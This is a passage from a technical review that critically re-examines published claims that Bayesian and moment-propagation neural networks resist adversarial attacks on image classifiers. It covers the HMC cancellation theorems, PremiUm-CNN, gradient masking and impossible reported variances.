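The drawback is the amount of computation. For MNIST, Carbone and colleagues drew 500 networks with ten time steps each. If every gradient uses all 60,000 training images, as exact HMC requires, this takes 5,000 passes through the data, compared with 20 for the deterministic network in the group's later experiments. Their largest HMC networks had about 1.8 million weights, while Feng and colleagues put the practical limit at a few hundred thousand. One can run a chain on a larger network, but the chain may not explore the posterior properly in a reasonable time. One reviewer of Carbone and colleagues' NeurIPS 2020 paper asked for evidence that the samples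 followed the posterior in such a high-dimensional problem.

### A toy case

Suppose that inputs have two coordinates, but all the data lie on the line $x_2 = 0$, and the correct output is $x_1$. The network

$$f(x) = x_1 + a\,x_2$$

then fits the data perfectly for any value of $a$. Let the posterior give probability one half each to $a = 2$ and $a = -2$, and let the sign of the output decide the label.

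At the input $(0.1, 0)$, both networks output 0.1 and predict the positive label. An attacker who may change $x_2$ by 0.2 can fool either one. Moving to $x_2 = -0.2$ changes the first network's output to $0.1 - 0.4 = -0.3$, and moving to $x_2 = 0.2$ does the same to the second. But the average of the two outputs is 0.1 for every value of $x_2$. The attacker can change its sign only by changing $x_1$, which also changes the correct answer.

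The corner pixels of MNIST are a similar case. They are black in every digit, so the training data contain no information about the weights attached to them. Ordinary training may leave these weights at their random starting values, which an attacker can exploit by brightening the corners. In the exact posterior, these weights keep their prior distribution, which is symmetric about zero.

The protection depends on this symmetry. If $a = 2$ had probability three quarters, the average slope would be 1, and moving to $x_2 = -0.2$ would change the average output to $-0.1$.

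### From the toy case to a theorem

Carbone and colleagues generalise the line to a smooth surface of lower dimension than the input space. This is plausible for images because very few arrangements of pixels look like a digit or a shoe.

The vanishing-gradient argument assumes a very wide network and unlimited data. Results on training such networks imply that the loss falls to zero everywhere on the surface, not just at the training points, so it does not change along the surface. If the surface extended in every direction around an image, the attacker would have no gradient to follow. Any gradient that remains must therefore point off the surface, where the data do not constrain the network.

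Carbone and colleagues then prove that every such network has a partner that matches it everywhere on the surface but has the opposite off-surface gradient at the attacked image. They construct the partner by adding to the original network a function that is zero on the surface and has the required slope off it. A sufficiently wide network can represent the sum. In the toy case, the partner of $a$ is $-a$.

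The last premise is that the prior is uninformative, for example uniform or a wide Gaussian. Networks that fit the data equally well then get equal posterior weight, so Carbone and colleagues conclude that the opposite gradients cancel.

This last step had a gap, because pairing each network with a partner does not guarantee that the average gradient is zero. The posterior must also give equal total weight to opposite gradients. When $a = 2$ has probability three quarters, for example, each network still has a partner, but the average slope is not zero. The NeurIPS reviewer who asked about the samples also objected that the proof did not show that the average was zero.

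Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, accept the point. They describe the cancellation as a conjecture in the earlier paper and prove it under more specific conditions. They assume independent Gaussian priors on the weights and biases. As such a network becomes infinitely wide, it turns into a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose average prediction has a simple form:

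$$m(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, K(x, x_i).$$

The kernel $K$ measures the similarity between the input $x$ and each training input $x_i$. The coefficients $\alpha_i$ depend on the training data but not on $x$. Suppose the kernel is a function of the dot product, $K(x, x_i) = g(x \cdot x_i)$. The slope of the average prediction in an off-surface direction $v$ is then

$$v \cdot \nabla m(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, g'(x \cdot x_i)\,(v \cdot x_i) = 0.$$

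Bortolussi and colleagues also assume that the surface is flat (a linear subspace), so $v$ is perpendicular to every training input and every term is zero. The same reasoning covers the kernels of common fully connected and convolutional networks, and extends to binary classification. It works for any amount of data; abundant data are needed only to remove the gradient along the surface.

Flatness is a demanding assumption because the average of two digits would also have to lie on the surface, and blending the pixels of two MNIST digits usually gives an image that looks like no real digit. If the surface curves, a direction perpendicular to it at one image need not be perpendicular to the other training images. Bortolussi and colleagues reasonably expect approximate cancellation where only nearby training images influence a prediction, since a smooth surface is nearly flat close up, but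 they do not prove it.

### How close real networks come to the limit

Experiments on small artificial problems give the theory some support. Carbone and colleagues trained HMC networks on the "half moons", two interlocking crescents of points in a plane, and found that the average gradient shrank as they added hidden units and training points. Bortolussi and colleagues placed data on a diagonal line in a plane and measured the gradients directly. Wider HMC networks had smaller gradients pointing off the line, while the gradient along the line stayed about the same. Deterministic networks had much larger gradients off the line, although these also shrank with width.

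The premises are harder to satisfy on images. An HMC network in the later experiments classified only 91.4% of clean MNIST digits correctly, so its loss on the surface was well above zero, and a gradient could remain along the surface as well as off it. Carbone and colleagues point out that nobody has a rigorous way to measure how close a given network is to the limit.

Approximate posteriors add another difficulty. If one fits a narrow Gaussian around a single trained network in the toy case, so that $a$ ranges from 1.9 to 2.1, the average slope is 2, and sampling more networks does not reduce it. Bortolussi and colleagues note that variational inference often underestimates uncertainty, which can make the resulting model behave like a deterministic network.

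Attacks transfer easily between networks, which is also evidence against symmetry. Attacking one of Goodfellow and colleagues' twelve MNIST networks fooled the ensemble almost as often as attacking all twelve. If the networks' off-surface gradients had been equally likely to point in opposite directions, an attack on one would have helped the others about as often as it harmed them. The result suggests that ordinary training favours some off-surface directions over others.

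### A zero gradient is not a safe neighbourhood

Even where the gradient vanishes exactly, the theorem covers only points on the surface. An attacker may go anywhere within the perturbation budget.

When the attacker in the infinite-width proof moves a distance $h$ from $x$ in the direction $v$, the dot products $x \cdot x_i$ don't change. If the kernel depended only on them, the average prediction wouldn't change at any distance. But the kernel of a wide neural network also depends on the squared length of the input, which rises from $\|x\|^2$ to $\|x\|^2 + h^2$. Because the slope of $h^2$ is zero at $h = 0$ and positive after that, the average prediction is flat at the surface but can change beyond it.

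In Bortolussi and colleagues' experiment with the diagonal line, the average off-line gradient of the Gaussian process is exactly zero on the line and non-zero away from it. Its size away from the line depends strongly on how much noise the model assumes in the data, and is larger when the model assumes less. PGD's random starting point would typically lie off the surface, where the theorem gives no protection, and real test images may not lie exactly on the surface either.

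The 2020 theorem has a further weakness because it concerns the gradient of the loss. By the chain rule, this is the gradient of the network's output multiplied by the slope of the loss with respect to that output. With squared error or cross-entropy, this slope is zero wherever the network fits the label perfectly. In the toy case, the squared error on an input with the label $x_1$ is

$$L = (a\,x_2)^2,$$

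and its gradient at $x_2 = 0$ is zero for every $a$. Each network on its own therefore has a vanishing loss gradient, although an attacker can easily fool it. Starting slightly off the line is enough to reveal the gradient, which then points further away from the line.

Another NeurIPS reviewer suggested a simpler proof of the theorem that relied on the loss being at its minimum when the prediction matches the label. But the same argument applies to a single network, so a vanishing loss gradient is not evidence that averaging has made a model robust. The later theorem avoids this problem because it is about the gradient of the output rather than the loss.

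Suppose each network in the toy case turns its output $f$ into a probability by applying the logistic function to $10f$. At $(0.1, 0)$, both networks give the correct label a probability of 0.73. At $(0.1, 0.2)$, one network gives it 0.993 and the other 0.047, which average to 0.52. The averaged prediction is still correct, but its confidence has fallen almost to chance, so a system that uses selective prediction might abstain.

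### The reported robustness

Carbone and colleagues tested HMC and variational networks on 500 images from each dataset, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1. They computed each attack's gradient from 250 sampled networks. For comparison, they tried randomly moving every pixel up or down by 0.1. The table gives robust accuracy.

| | Random changes | FGSM | PGD, 15 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 85.0% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
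| MNIST, variational | 95.6% | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| FashionMNIST, HMC | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.6% |
| FashionMNIST, variational | 74.4% | 83.4% | 91.6% |

In three of the four rows, random changes lowered accuracy more than PGD did. Carbone and colleagues took this as confirmation that the gradients had vanished and the attacks had become ineffective, but it is also a standard sign of gradient masking. In the first row, PGD missed adversarial examples within the budget for at least 12% of the images, so that network's robust accuracy was at most 85.0%.

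The paper's plots of shrinking gradients are also weaker evidence than they appear, because averaging reduces noise even when the expected gradient isn't zero. The plots show the components of the average gradient approaching zero as the number of sampled networks rises to 100. Suppose that a pixel's gradient has a mean of 0.01 across the networks and a standard deviation of 0.1. A single network's gradient is then typically around 0.1, and the average over 100 networks is around 0.01, so a plot would show a steep decline. Yet the average has the right sign 84% of the time, or 94% with 250 networks, and FGSM and PGD use only the sign. Carbone and colleagues recognised that a tiny gradient with a meaningful sign could still guide an attack, so they also ran the attacks.

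The 2020 results table had no deterministic network for comparison, as a reviewer pointed out. The extended paper added one. Its preprint gives these MNIST results for networks with one hidden layer, at the same budget of 0.1:

| MNIST | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 98.4% | 37.6% | 33.4% | 35.8% |
| Variational | 97.4% | 62.3% | 50.8% | 51.2% |
| HMC | 91.4% | 87.6% | 86.4% | 85.9% |

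The order matches the theory, with the best approximation to the posterior keeping the most accuracy. The order is the same on FashionMNIST at a budget of 0.05, where accuracy under PGD was 41.0%, 58.1% and 63.9%. However, the variational network's accuracy under PGD on MNIST is far below the 93.8% reported in the first paper. The two networks had different settings, but such a large difference suggests that the original result was fragile. The extended paper still describes an attack that averages the gradients of the networks' separate losses, which can be weaker than attacking the averaged prediction.

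Both papers also compare more than 1,000 Bayesian networks with different settings. Among the HMC networks, the more accurate ones were also more robust to FGSM, whereas deterministic networks showed the opposite pattern. Variational networks behaved more like deterministic ones. Robustness was measured by how little the predicted probabilities changed under attack, so a network with masked gradients would score well. The attack budgets also differed between the three kinds of network, which makes direct comparison hard.

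Because the theorem covers only gradient-based attacks, Bortolussi and colleagues also tried ZOO, a black-box attack that queries the model. HMC networks again did best. But ZOO is not a fully independent check, because it estimates the gradient from how the output responds to tiny changes in the input. If the probabilities have rounded to exactly 0 and 1, these changes may leave the output unchanged, in which case ZOO fails for the same reason as PGD.

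### The 2024 re-evaluation

Feng and colleagues examined the code for the 2020 experiments and found three faults. The attack averaged the gradients of the losses when it should have taken the gradient of the loss of the averaged prediction. The networks' logits were so large that the gradient was numerically zero for a large share of the samples. The code also applied the softmax twice, the same error as in the cats-and-dogs experiment.

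To repair the attack, they removed the extra softmax, attacked the averaged prediction and divided the scores by 100 while computing the adversarial examples. They then tested these examples on the original, unscaled network. If the true class leads its only rival by 200 points, its probability rounds to exactly 1 and the gradient vanishes. Dividing the scores by 100 cuts the lead to 2 points, which lowers the probability to 0.88 and makes the gradient usable again. The scaling doesn't change which class has the highest score in any one network.

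| MNIST | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, reported in 2020 | – | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| HMC, re-evaluated | 95.89% | 11.62% | 2.19% |
| Variational, reported in 2020 | – | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| Variational, re-evaluated | 97.35% | 51.45% | 0.07% |

The HMC network's re-evaluated clean accuracy is slightly below its reported accuracy under PGD. With only 500 attacked images, the difference is within sampling error, so the original attack apparently had almost no effect.

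But part of the drop comes from a more powerful attacker. Feng and colleagues took 40 PGD steps instead of 15, and they describe the corrected attack as having a budget of 0.3, three times the original. The deterministic network in the extended paper already lost about two thirds of its accuracy at 0.1, so an undefended network would be expected to fail at 0.3. The table therefore shows that these posteriors are not robust at the usual MNIST budget, but it does not show how much of the 97.0% would have survived a correct attack at 0.1. In networks they trained themselves, Feng and colleagues also found no marked advantage for Bayesian networks at smaller budgets.

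The FGSM result is the most direct test of the cancellation, because FGSM uses only the gradient at the original image, where the average gradient should vanish under the theorem. If only noise remained there, FGSM would do about as much damage as random changes of the same size. Random changes of 0.3 would do some harm, but probably not enough to reduce accuracy from 95.89% to 11.62%. The gradients of this HMC network therefore seem not to have cancelled.

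Feng and colleagues call the theoretical considerations correct, but say that the infinite limit does not seem to support the reported experimental results. They also cite a 2021 thesis by Arno Blaas, who found no difference in robustness between an HMC network and a deterministic one on MNIST and FashionMNIST.

Carbone and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. Their code page now directs readers to an updated version of the code and experiments, without giving a reason. The journal version of the extended paper still concludes that Bayesian networks can combine high accuracy with robustness. It does not discuss the re-evaluation, but it was last revised in February 2024, so the criticism may have come too late to be included.

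## PremiUm-CNN: carrying means and covariances through the network

Several of the sampled defences looked robust only because the attack used too few networks or averaged their gradients badly. Moment propagation avoids sampling the weights by carrying means and covariances through the layers in a single pass. *PremiUm-CNN* (Dera, Bouaynaya and colleagues, 2021) built convolutional networks this way and reported 69.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a PGD attack that reduced an ordinary residual network to 13.8%. The attacks were too narrow to establish such robustness, which would be remarkable for a network trained only on clean images.

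### A forerunner that propagates input noise

*Lightweight Probabilistic Deep Networks* (Gast and Roth, 2018) uses a simpler form of moment propagation called assumed density filtering. Its networks have fixed weights, and the uncertainty comes from a little Gaussian noise that the method assumes in the input. After each layer, the method replaces the true output distribution with independent Gaussians that have the same means and variances.

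Gast and Roth also changed the output layer in some of their networks, replacing the softmax with a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of class probabilities. Its mean serves as the prediction, and its scale expresses how far the probabilities might lie from that mean. They tested the two changes separately, so their results show which one helped. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy under FGSM.

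| Propagates uncertainty? | Output layer | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (deterministic) | Softmax | 46.7% | 35.8% | 24.0% |
| Yes | Softmax of the mean | 20.6% | 6.7% | 6.1% |
| Yes | Dirichlet | 55.9% | 43.0% | 25.2% |
| No | Dirichlet | 66.5% | 46.3% | 23.2% |

With a softmax output, the network that propagated uncertainty did much worse than the deterministic one. The improvement came from the Dirichlet layer and its training loss, and at the two smaller budgets this improvement was larger without propagation. It is also uncertain, because FGSM takes only one step. PremiUm-CNN also changes the training loss along with the propagation, and its experiments don't separate their effects.

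### Layer by layer

PremiUm-CNN puts the uncertainty in the weights. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across the image and takes a weighted sum at each position. If each row of a matrix $\tilde X$ holds one image patch, and the kernel's weights have mean $m$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the outputs are Gaussian:

$$z \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\tilde X m,\ \tilde X \Sigma \tilde X^\top\big).$$

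Suppose a kernel has two weights with means 0.5 and −0.5, each with variance 0.01, and is applied to the patches (1, 2) and (2, 3). Both outputs have mean −0.5. Their variances are 0.05 and 0.13, and their covariance is 0.08. The outputs vary together because both depend on the same two uncertain weights.

Dera and colleagues start from a distribution that allows correlations within a kernel, but in practice simplify it to one variance per kernel. This adds very few parameters, but the posterior is cruder than Adv-BNN's, which learns a separate variance for every weight.

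The next step is an activation function $\psi$, which the network applies to each output separately. The simpler version of PremiUm-CNN, called extended variational density propagation (exVDP), treats the function as a straight line around the mean:

$$\mu_g \approx \psi(\mu_z), \qquad \Sigma_g \approx \Sigma_z \odot \big(\psi'(\mu_z)\,\psi'(\mu_z)^\top\big).$$

If the slope at the mean is 0.5, for example, the variance falls to a quarter. A max-pooling layer then keeps the largest mean in each small region and the matching rows and columns of the covariance matrix.

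In a dense layer, every output is a weighted sum of all the features $b$. Both the features and the weights $w_i$ are now random, so each output is a product of two random vectors. If they are independent, the moments are exact:

$$\mathbb{E}[f_i] = m_i^\top \mu_b, \qquad \mathrm{Var}[f_i] = \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_i\Sigma_b) + m_i^\top \Sigma_b\, m_i + \mu_b^\top \Sigma_i\, \mu_b .$$

With a single feature of mean 3 and variance 0.5, and a weight of mean 2 and variance 0.1, the output has mean 6 and variance 2.95. Uncertainty in the feature contributes 2 of this variance, uncertainty in the weight 0.9, and their interaction 0.05. Different outputs have covariance $m_i^\top\Sigma_b m_j$ because they share the same features. Later convolutional layers use the same rule.

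Finally, the softmax turns the scores into class probabilities. PremiUm-CNN again uses a straight-line approximation:

$$\mu_y \approx \mathrm{softmax}(\mu_f), \qquad \Sigma_y \approx J\,\Sigma_f\,J^\top .$$

The matrix $J$ contains the slopes of the softmax, which are $p_i(1-p_i)$ on the diagonal and $-p_ip_j$ elsewhere.

None of exVDP's formulas for the mean contains a covariance, so it predicts the same label as a deterministic network with every weight set to its mean. Wieczorek, de Andrade and colleagues (2026) make this point about a more recent first-order method in *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning*. Carrying the covariance through the network at test time therefore cannot make exVDP's labels more robust. Any gain in accuracy must come from training, which may have found better mean weights.

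In the first-order method, the mean scores depend only on the mean features, however uncertain those features are. This contradicts an explanation given with the first version of the method. In *Extended Variational Inference for Propagating Uncertainty in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Dera, Rasool and Bouaynaya (2019) suggested that the network resists attack because it weighs features according to their confidence.

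### One ReLU, four answers

The most common activation function, the ReLU, leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. For a Gaussian input with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the exact mean of the output is

$$\mu\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma) + \sigma\,\phi(\mu/\sigma),$$

where $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative distribution of a standard Gaussian. Gast and Roth used this formula and a similar one for the variance. With mean 0 and variance 1, the output has mean 0.399 and variance 0.341.

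The straight-line rule gives a mean of 0. The variance it gives depends on the slope one assigns to the ReLU at zero, where the function has a corner. A slope of 0 gives a variance of 0, and a slope of 1 gives a variance of 1.

To reduce such errors, Dera and colleagues also built an unscented version, unVDP. It represents the $d$ inputs to the activation function by $2d$ carefully placed "sigma points":

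$$z^{(i)} = \mu_z \pm \Big(\sqrt{d\,\Sigma_z}\Big)_i, \qquad i = 1, \dots, d,$$

where the subscript picks a row of the matrix square root. The method applies the activation function to each point, then computes the mean and covariance of the results. With one input, the points are 1 and −1, the ReLU turns them into 1 and 0, and the estimates are 0.5 for the mean and 0.25 for the variance.

Carannante, Dera and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning via Ensemble Density Propagation in Deep Neural Networks*, use random points instead. Their method draws $N$ samples from the Gaussian before each activation function, applies the function to them, and computes the sample mean and covariance of the results. This is still moment propagation, because each sample represents one layer's values, not a whole network. With $N = 1{,}000$, the estimated mean in the example would typically be within about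 0.02 of 0.399.

| Method | Output mean | Output variance |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.399 | 0.341 |
| First-order | 0 | 0 or 1, depending on the slope |
| Unscented | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 random samples | about 0.40 | about 0.34 |

The unscented rule can do much worse with many inputs. An MNIST feature map in PremiUm-CNN has 24 × 24 = 576 values, which requires 1,152 sigma points. If the values were uncorrelated, each with mean 0 and variance 1, every point would move a single value by 24 standard deviations and leave the rest at zero. The estimated mean after a ReLU would then be 24/1,152, or 0.02. If the values were perfectly correlated, it would be 0.5, as with one input. Real feature maps probably lie between these two cases, so the unscented version is not necessarily more accurate than the simple example suggests.

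### A loss that contains the covariance

An ordinary classifier trains on the cross-entropy. PremiUm-CNN instead treats the label $y$, written as 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, as a draw from a Gaussian with the network's output mean and covariance. Apart from constants and the penalty from the evidence lower bound, the loss for one image is

$$\tfrac12\log|\Sigma_y| + \tfrac12\,(y-\mu_y)^\top\,\Sigma_y^{-1}\,(y-\mu_y).$$

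The first term penalises large variances, and the second penalises errors that are large compared with the predicted variance. For a single output with an error of 0.5, a variance of 0.01 gives a loss of 10.2, a variance of 4 gives 0.72, and a variance of 0.25 gives −0.19. The loss is lowest when the variance equals the squared error, so training encourages the network to predict larger variances for images it gets wrong.

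The loss is undefined as written. Class probabilities always sum to 1, so under the straight-line rule every row of $\Sigma_y$ sums to zero, and the matrix therefore has determinant zero and no inverse. An implementation has to alter the matrix, for example by adding a small constant to its diagonal, and that constant can strongly affect training.

The 2019 version of the loss uses the scores before the softmax instead, which avoids this problem but pulls those scores towards 1 and 0. With ten classes, scores of exactly 1 and 0 give the true class a probability of only 23%, the same as under the double softmax. Dera and colleagues suspect that PremiUm-CNN's robustness comes from smaller scores, an effect called logit squeezing. As they acknowledge, later work found that deliberately squeezing the scores can mask gradients without making a network robust.

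### The reported robustness

The attacker has white-box access and tries to make the network give one particular wrong label ("3" on MNIST and "cat" on CIFAR-10). The MNIST networks have a single convolutional layer. The "sampled weights" network is a Gaussian variational network that samples its weights, much like Adv-BNN but without adversarial training.

| MNIST | Unscented | First-order | Sampled weights | Deterministic |
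|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 97.9% | 97.8% | 97.8% | 97.7% |
| FGSM, 0.1 | 97.5% | 96.6% | 91.5% | 58.7% |
| FGSM, 0.2 | 84.9% | 84.4% | 45.9% | 14.7% |
| FGSM, 0.3 | 66.1% | 51.6% | 16.5% | 14.5% |
| Time per image | 26 ms | 12 ms | 0.3 ms | 0.2 ms |

On CIFAR-10, Dera and colleagues first used a network with six convolutional layers:

| CIFAR-10, six layers | Unscented | First-order | Sampled weights | Dropout |
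|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 92.5% | 91.8% | 92.1% | 91.5% |
| FGSM, low | 88.2% | 88.1% | 76.2% | 77.0% |
| FGSM, medium | 85.4% | 82.3% | 69.1% | 53.0% |
| FGSM, high | 76.5% | 67.7% | 42.2% | 33.0% |
| Time per image | 115 ms | 50 ms | 10 ms | 8 ms |

They then tested a plain network with ten convolutional layers and an 18-layer residual network (ResNet), in which each block of layers adds its output to its input. The attacks included PGD with 40 steps. For the black-box attack, they crafted the images on a network of the same design without moment propagation.

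| CIFAR-10, deeper networks | Unscented | First-order | Dropout | ResNet with moments | Ordinary ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91.7% | 91.8% | 91.7% | 90.0% | 91.1% |
| FGSM, high | 71.1% | 70.6% | 56.9% | 79.1% | 47.5% |
| PGD, low | 91.1% | 91.2% | 85.5% | 88.6% | 75.1% |
| PGD, medium | 82.8% | 82.2% | 54.7% | 78.4% | 23.3% |
| PGD, high | 70.5% | 69.7% | 42.9% | 69.8% | 13.8% |
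| Black-box PGD, high | 88.6% | 88.5% | – | 79.3% | – |

The widely quoted 69.7% comes from the plain network with first-order propagation. The fairest comparison is between the two residual networks, where the gap is nearly the same (69.8% against 13.8%).

Carannante and colleagues tested ensemble density propagation only under FGSM. On MNIST, its accuracy was 95% at a budget of 0.1 and 83% at 0.2, compared with 95% and 81% for the first-order method and 58% and 14% for a deterministic network. On CIFAR-10 at a noise level of 5%, its accuracy was 82%, compared with 80% for the first-order method and 52% for dropout. Random sampling at each activation therefore improved little on the first-order approximation.

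The unscented version's advantage is also inconsistent. On MNIST at the largest budget, it was 14.5 points more accurate than the first-order version, but on the deeper CIFAR-10 network under PGD the difference was less than a point. If a better approximation of the moments made the networks more robust, a deeper network should benefit more, because approximation errors accumulate over more layers.

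A more modest and more credible benefit of moment propagation is resistance to random noise. With strong Gaussian noise on MNIST, the first-order network scored 73.4%, compared with 55.9% for the deterministic one. The loss rewards small output variances, and one part of each variance, $m_i^\top\Sigma_b m_i$, measures how much random variation in its input features a layer passes on. Training can therefore make a network less sensitive to random changes, but such changes do far less damage than an attack of the same size.

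Dera and colleagues also divided radar images and brain scans into regions by classifying small patches. Under the strongest FGSM attack on radar images of a German landscape, the unscented network was 68.7% accurate and the ordinary one 59.3%, a much smaller gap than on MNIST. For brain scans, they measured the overlap between the predicted and true tumour, where 1 is a perfect match. An FGSM attack lowered this from 0.853 to 0.817 for the unscented network and from 0.781 to 0.434 for an ordinary one. Uncertainty was highest along the tumour's edges, where a doctor would most want to check the result.

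### Why the attacks settle little

For the deeper CIFAR-10 networks, the attack's budget was a third of a stated noise level. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the three budgets are about 0.0033, 0.0167 and 0.033, and the largest equals 8.5/255. A result of 69.7% at the largest budget would be close to the best on RobustBench, even though the network is small and had no adversarial training. The first-order network also assigns labels as an ordinary deterministic network does, and ordinary networks trained on clean images normally score near zero at this budget. The result is therefore more likely due to a weak attack than to real robustness.

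One weakness is that the attack targets only one class. A picture of a truck may lie close to the boundary with "automobile" but far from the boundary with "cat". An attack targeting "cat" then fails, though an attacker who wanted any wrong label would have succeeded.

The fixed target also affects the baseline, because one tenth of the CIFAR-10 test images are cats, and pushing a cat towards "cat" does no harm. If those images stayed in the test, a fully successful attack would leave about 10% accuracy, so the ResNet's 13.8% means that the attack fooled it on nearly all the non-cat images. This shows that the attack worked on an undefended network, which makes the difference from PremiUm-CNN harder to dismiss. It does not show that the attack suited both networks equally well.

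Another doubt concerns the PGD step size, which Dera and colleagues give as 1. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, this is 30 times the largest budget, so each step would move every pixel to the edge of its allowed range, and the attack could not make small corrections. If the step was actually 1/255, it was reasonable. The results are consistent with such a problem, though they don't prove it. On the first-order network, 40 steps of PGD lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points more than a single FGSM step, compared with 33.7 points more on the ordinary ResNet.

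Dera and colleagues checked for gradient masking by comparing white-box with black-box attacks. At the highest PGD level, the white-box attack reduced the first-order network's accuracy to 69.7%, and the black-box attack reduced it only to 88.5%. The network's gradients therefore gave the attacker useful information, which counts against complete masking. Partial masking remains possible because the black-box attack was weak. Its images came from a single undefended network, and targeted attacks usually transfer poorly. For the residual network under strong FGSM, the white-box attack had no advantage, with accuracy at 79.1% compared with 79.0% for the black-box attack.

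A simple and much better test of the first-order version would be to copy its mean weights into an ordinary network, which gives the same labels, and run AutoAttack on that network with the usual cross-entropy. The attack would need no sampling, and the unusual training loss could not interfere with its gradients. The unscented version is also deterministic, but the attack would have to go through the sigma points.

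As of December 2026, no one appears to have independently tested PremiUm-CNN or ensemble density propagation with AutoAttack or a similar attack suite. The closest work is the re-evaluation by Feng and colleagues, which covered other kinds of Bayesian neural networks.

### A variance of 6.82

Carannante and colleagues also use the output covariance as a warning of attack in both groups of experiments. In one example, an attack makes the network classify a handwritten 2 as a 3, with a probability of 0.82 and a variance of 6.82. They present the large variance as a sign that the network is uncertain about its prediction.

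But a quantity between 0 and 1 cannot have a variance above 0.25, which it reaches only if it is 0 half the time and 1 the other half. With a mean of 0.82, the limit is 0.82 × 0.18, or 0.15, and the reported variance is about 46 times that. Dera and colleagues also report average variances on MNIST from about 1.8 to over 5, but even the sum of the variances of all ten class probabilities cannot exceed 0.9.

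The error comes from the straight-line approximation of the softmax. A line has no upper or lower limit, so when the scores vary widely, the approximation allows probabilities far outside the range from 0 to 1. One can recover the spread of the scores by dividing the reported variance by the squared slope of the softmax, $p^2(1-p)^2$. The result is the variance of the gap between the predicted class's score and a weighted average of the others. For the three images that Carannante and colleagues print, this gives:

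| Image of a 2 | Predicted class | Its probability | Reported variance | Variance of the score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2 | 0.998 | 0.0013 | about 500 |
| Gaussian noise | 2 | 0.983 | 0.046 | about 170 |
| Attacked | 3 | 0.820 | 6.82 | about 310 |

The reported variance rises more than 5,000-fold from the clean to the attacked image, even though the scores entering the softmax vary less. The whole increase comes from the softmax, which is steeper when the prediction is less one-sided. In these examples, the variance therefore adds no warning beyond the probability of 0.82.

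The probabilities are also not a proper average over the weight distribution. If the score gap were Gaussian with these variances, averaging the softmax over it would give the clean 2 a probability of about 0.6 instead of 0.998, and the attacked image's "3" a probability of just over 0.5. Carannante and colleagues call the variance calibrated but report no measure of calibration.

An impossible variance could still be useful for ranking images, as long as it is higher for attacked images than for clean ones. Dera and colleagues' plots show that the average variance rises with the strength of the noise, and rises faster for attacks than for Gaussian noise. But they do not report how many attacked images a given threshold would detect, or how many clean ones it would reject.

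They also propose a way to tell attacks from ordinary noise. When every attack on MNIST targeted "3", the average covariance matrix showed large values between "3" and the other digits, while Gaussian noise produced no clear pattern. This may just reflect predictions split between "3" and the true digit, which the softmax's derivatives turn into large covariances. A sloppy 5 that resembles a 3 could produce the same pattern, so an average over 10,000 attacked images does not show that the method can recognise an individual attacked image.

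Nobody appears to have attacked the covariance, and the softmax may make this easy. If the variance of the score gap stays at 310 while the attacker pushes the probability of "3" from 0.82 to 0.999, the reported variance falls from about 6.8 to 0.0003, below that of the clean image. An attack might therefore succeed just by continuing after the label has changed, as it did against the dropout score of Feinman and colleagues. An attacker could also add the variance to the objective and reduce it directly, because the whole computation is differentiable.

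### Larger networks and transformers

Full covariance matrices require a lot of memory and computation. The matrix for a 24 × 24 feature map has 331,776 entries, and a layer with 32 kernels has 32 such matrices. This helps explain why PremiUm-CNN took 60 to 130 times as long per MNIST image as a deterministic network, despite having almost the same number of parameters.

Later methods therefore often keep only the variances. Angelini, Bouaynaya and Rasool (2023) did this in *Variational Density Propagation Continual Learning*, a study of networks that learn one task after another, and noted that it makes the propagated variances less accurate. Suppose two features each have variance 1 and always move together. Their difference has variance 0 and their sum has variance 4, but a method that ignores the covariance gives 2 for both.

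Transformers, the design behind today's language models, make the problem worse. *Kalman Bayesian Transformer* (2025) describes carrying means and covariances through a transformer's layers, again with a linear approximation at the softmax. *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (2026) reports that variances can grow quickly with depth, because uncertainty in the attention scores multiplies uncertainty in the values they weight. Full covariances might correct this, but a single token with 4,096 features would need a matrix with 16.8 million entries.

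Wieczorek and colleagues have made the most practical version so far. They keep only variances but replace the straight-line rule with exact moments at each activation function. They also derived a rule for normalisation layers, which normally divide features by their standard deviation. The rule adds the features' average uncertainty to their variance before taking the square root. If the feature means have a variance of 1 and the average uncertainty is 0.5, the layer divides by $\sqrt{1.5}$ instead of 1, which shrinks the features by about 18%. Unlike in exVDP, uncertainty can therefore change the prediction. A short calibration step then fits scaling factors for the variances at several layers to correct errors that build up with depth.

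The method takes 2.2 to 2.9 times as long as a single sampled pass. Wieczorek and colleagues measured how many inputs a model can make predictions for while keeping its error rate on those predictions at 0.5%. The "mean network" sets every weight to its mean, and the first-order method is *Streamlining*, a 2025 method for large networks.

| Share answered at 0.5% error | Mean network | First-order | Wieczorek and colleagues |
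|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 7.1% | 10.1% | 10.8% |
| CIFAR-100, vision transformer | 39.2% | 36.7% | 45.1% |
| NLVR2 (matching sentences to pairs of photographs) | 8.5% | 8.2% | 14.6% |

On CIFAR-100, the first-order method reduced the calibration error from 4.64% to 3.01% but did not increase the share of images the model could safely classify. The newer method reduced the error to 1.91% and also increased that share.

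These gains are for unattacked inputs, and there seems to be no published test of moment propagation in a transformer under attack. The newer method's predictions no longer match those of the mean network, so a tester could not simply attack an ordinary copy of that network. The tester could still compute gradients through the propagated means and variances to attack the label and the uncertainty together.

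## Certificates for random networks: bound propagation and randomised smoothing

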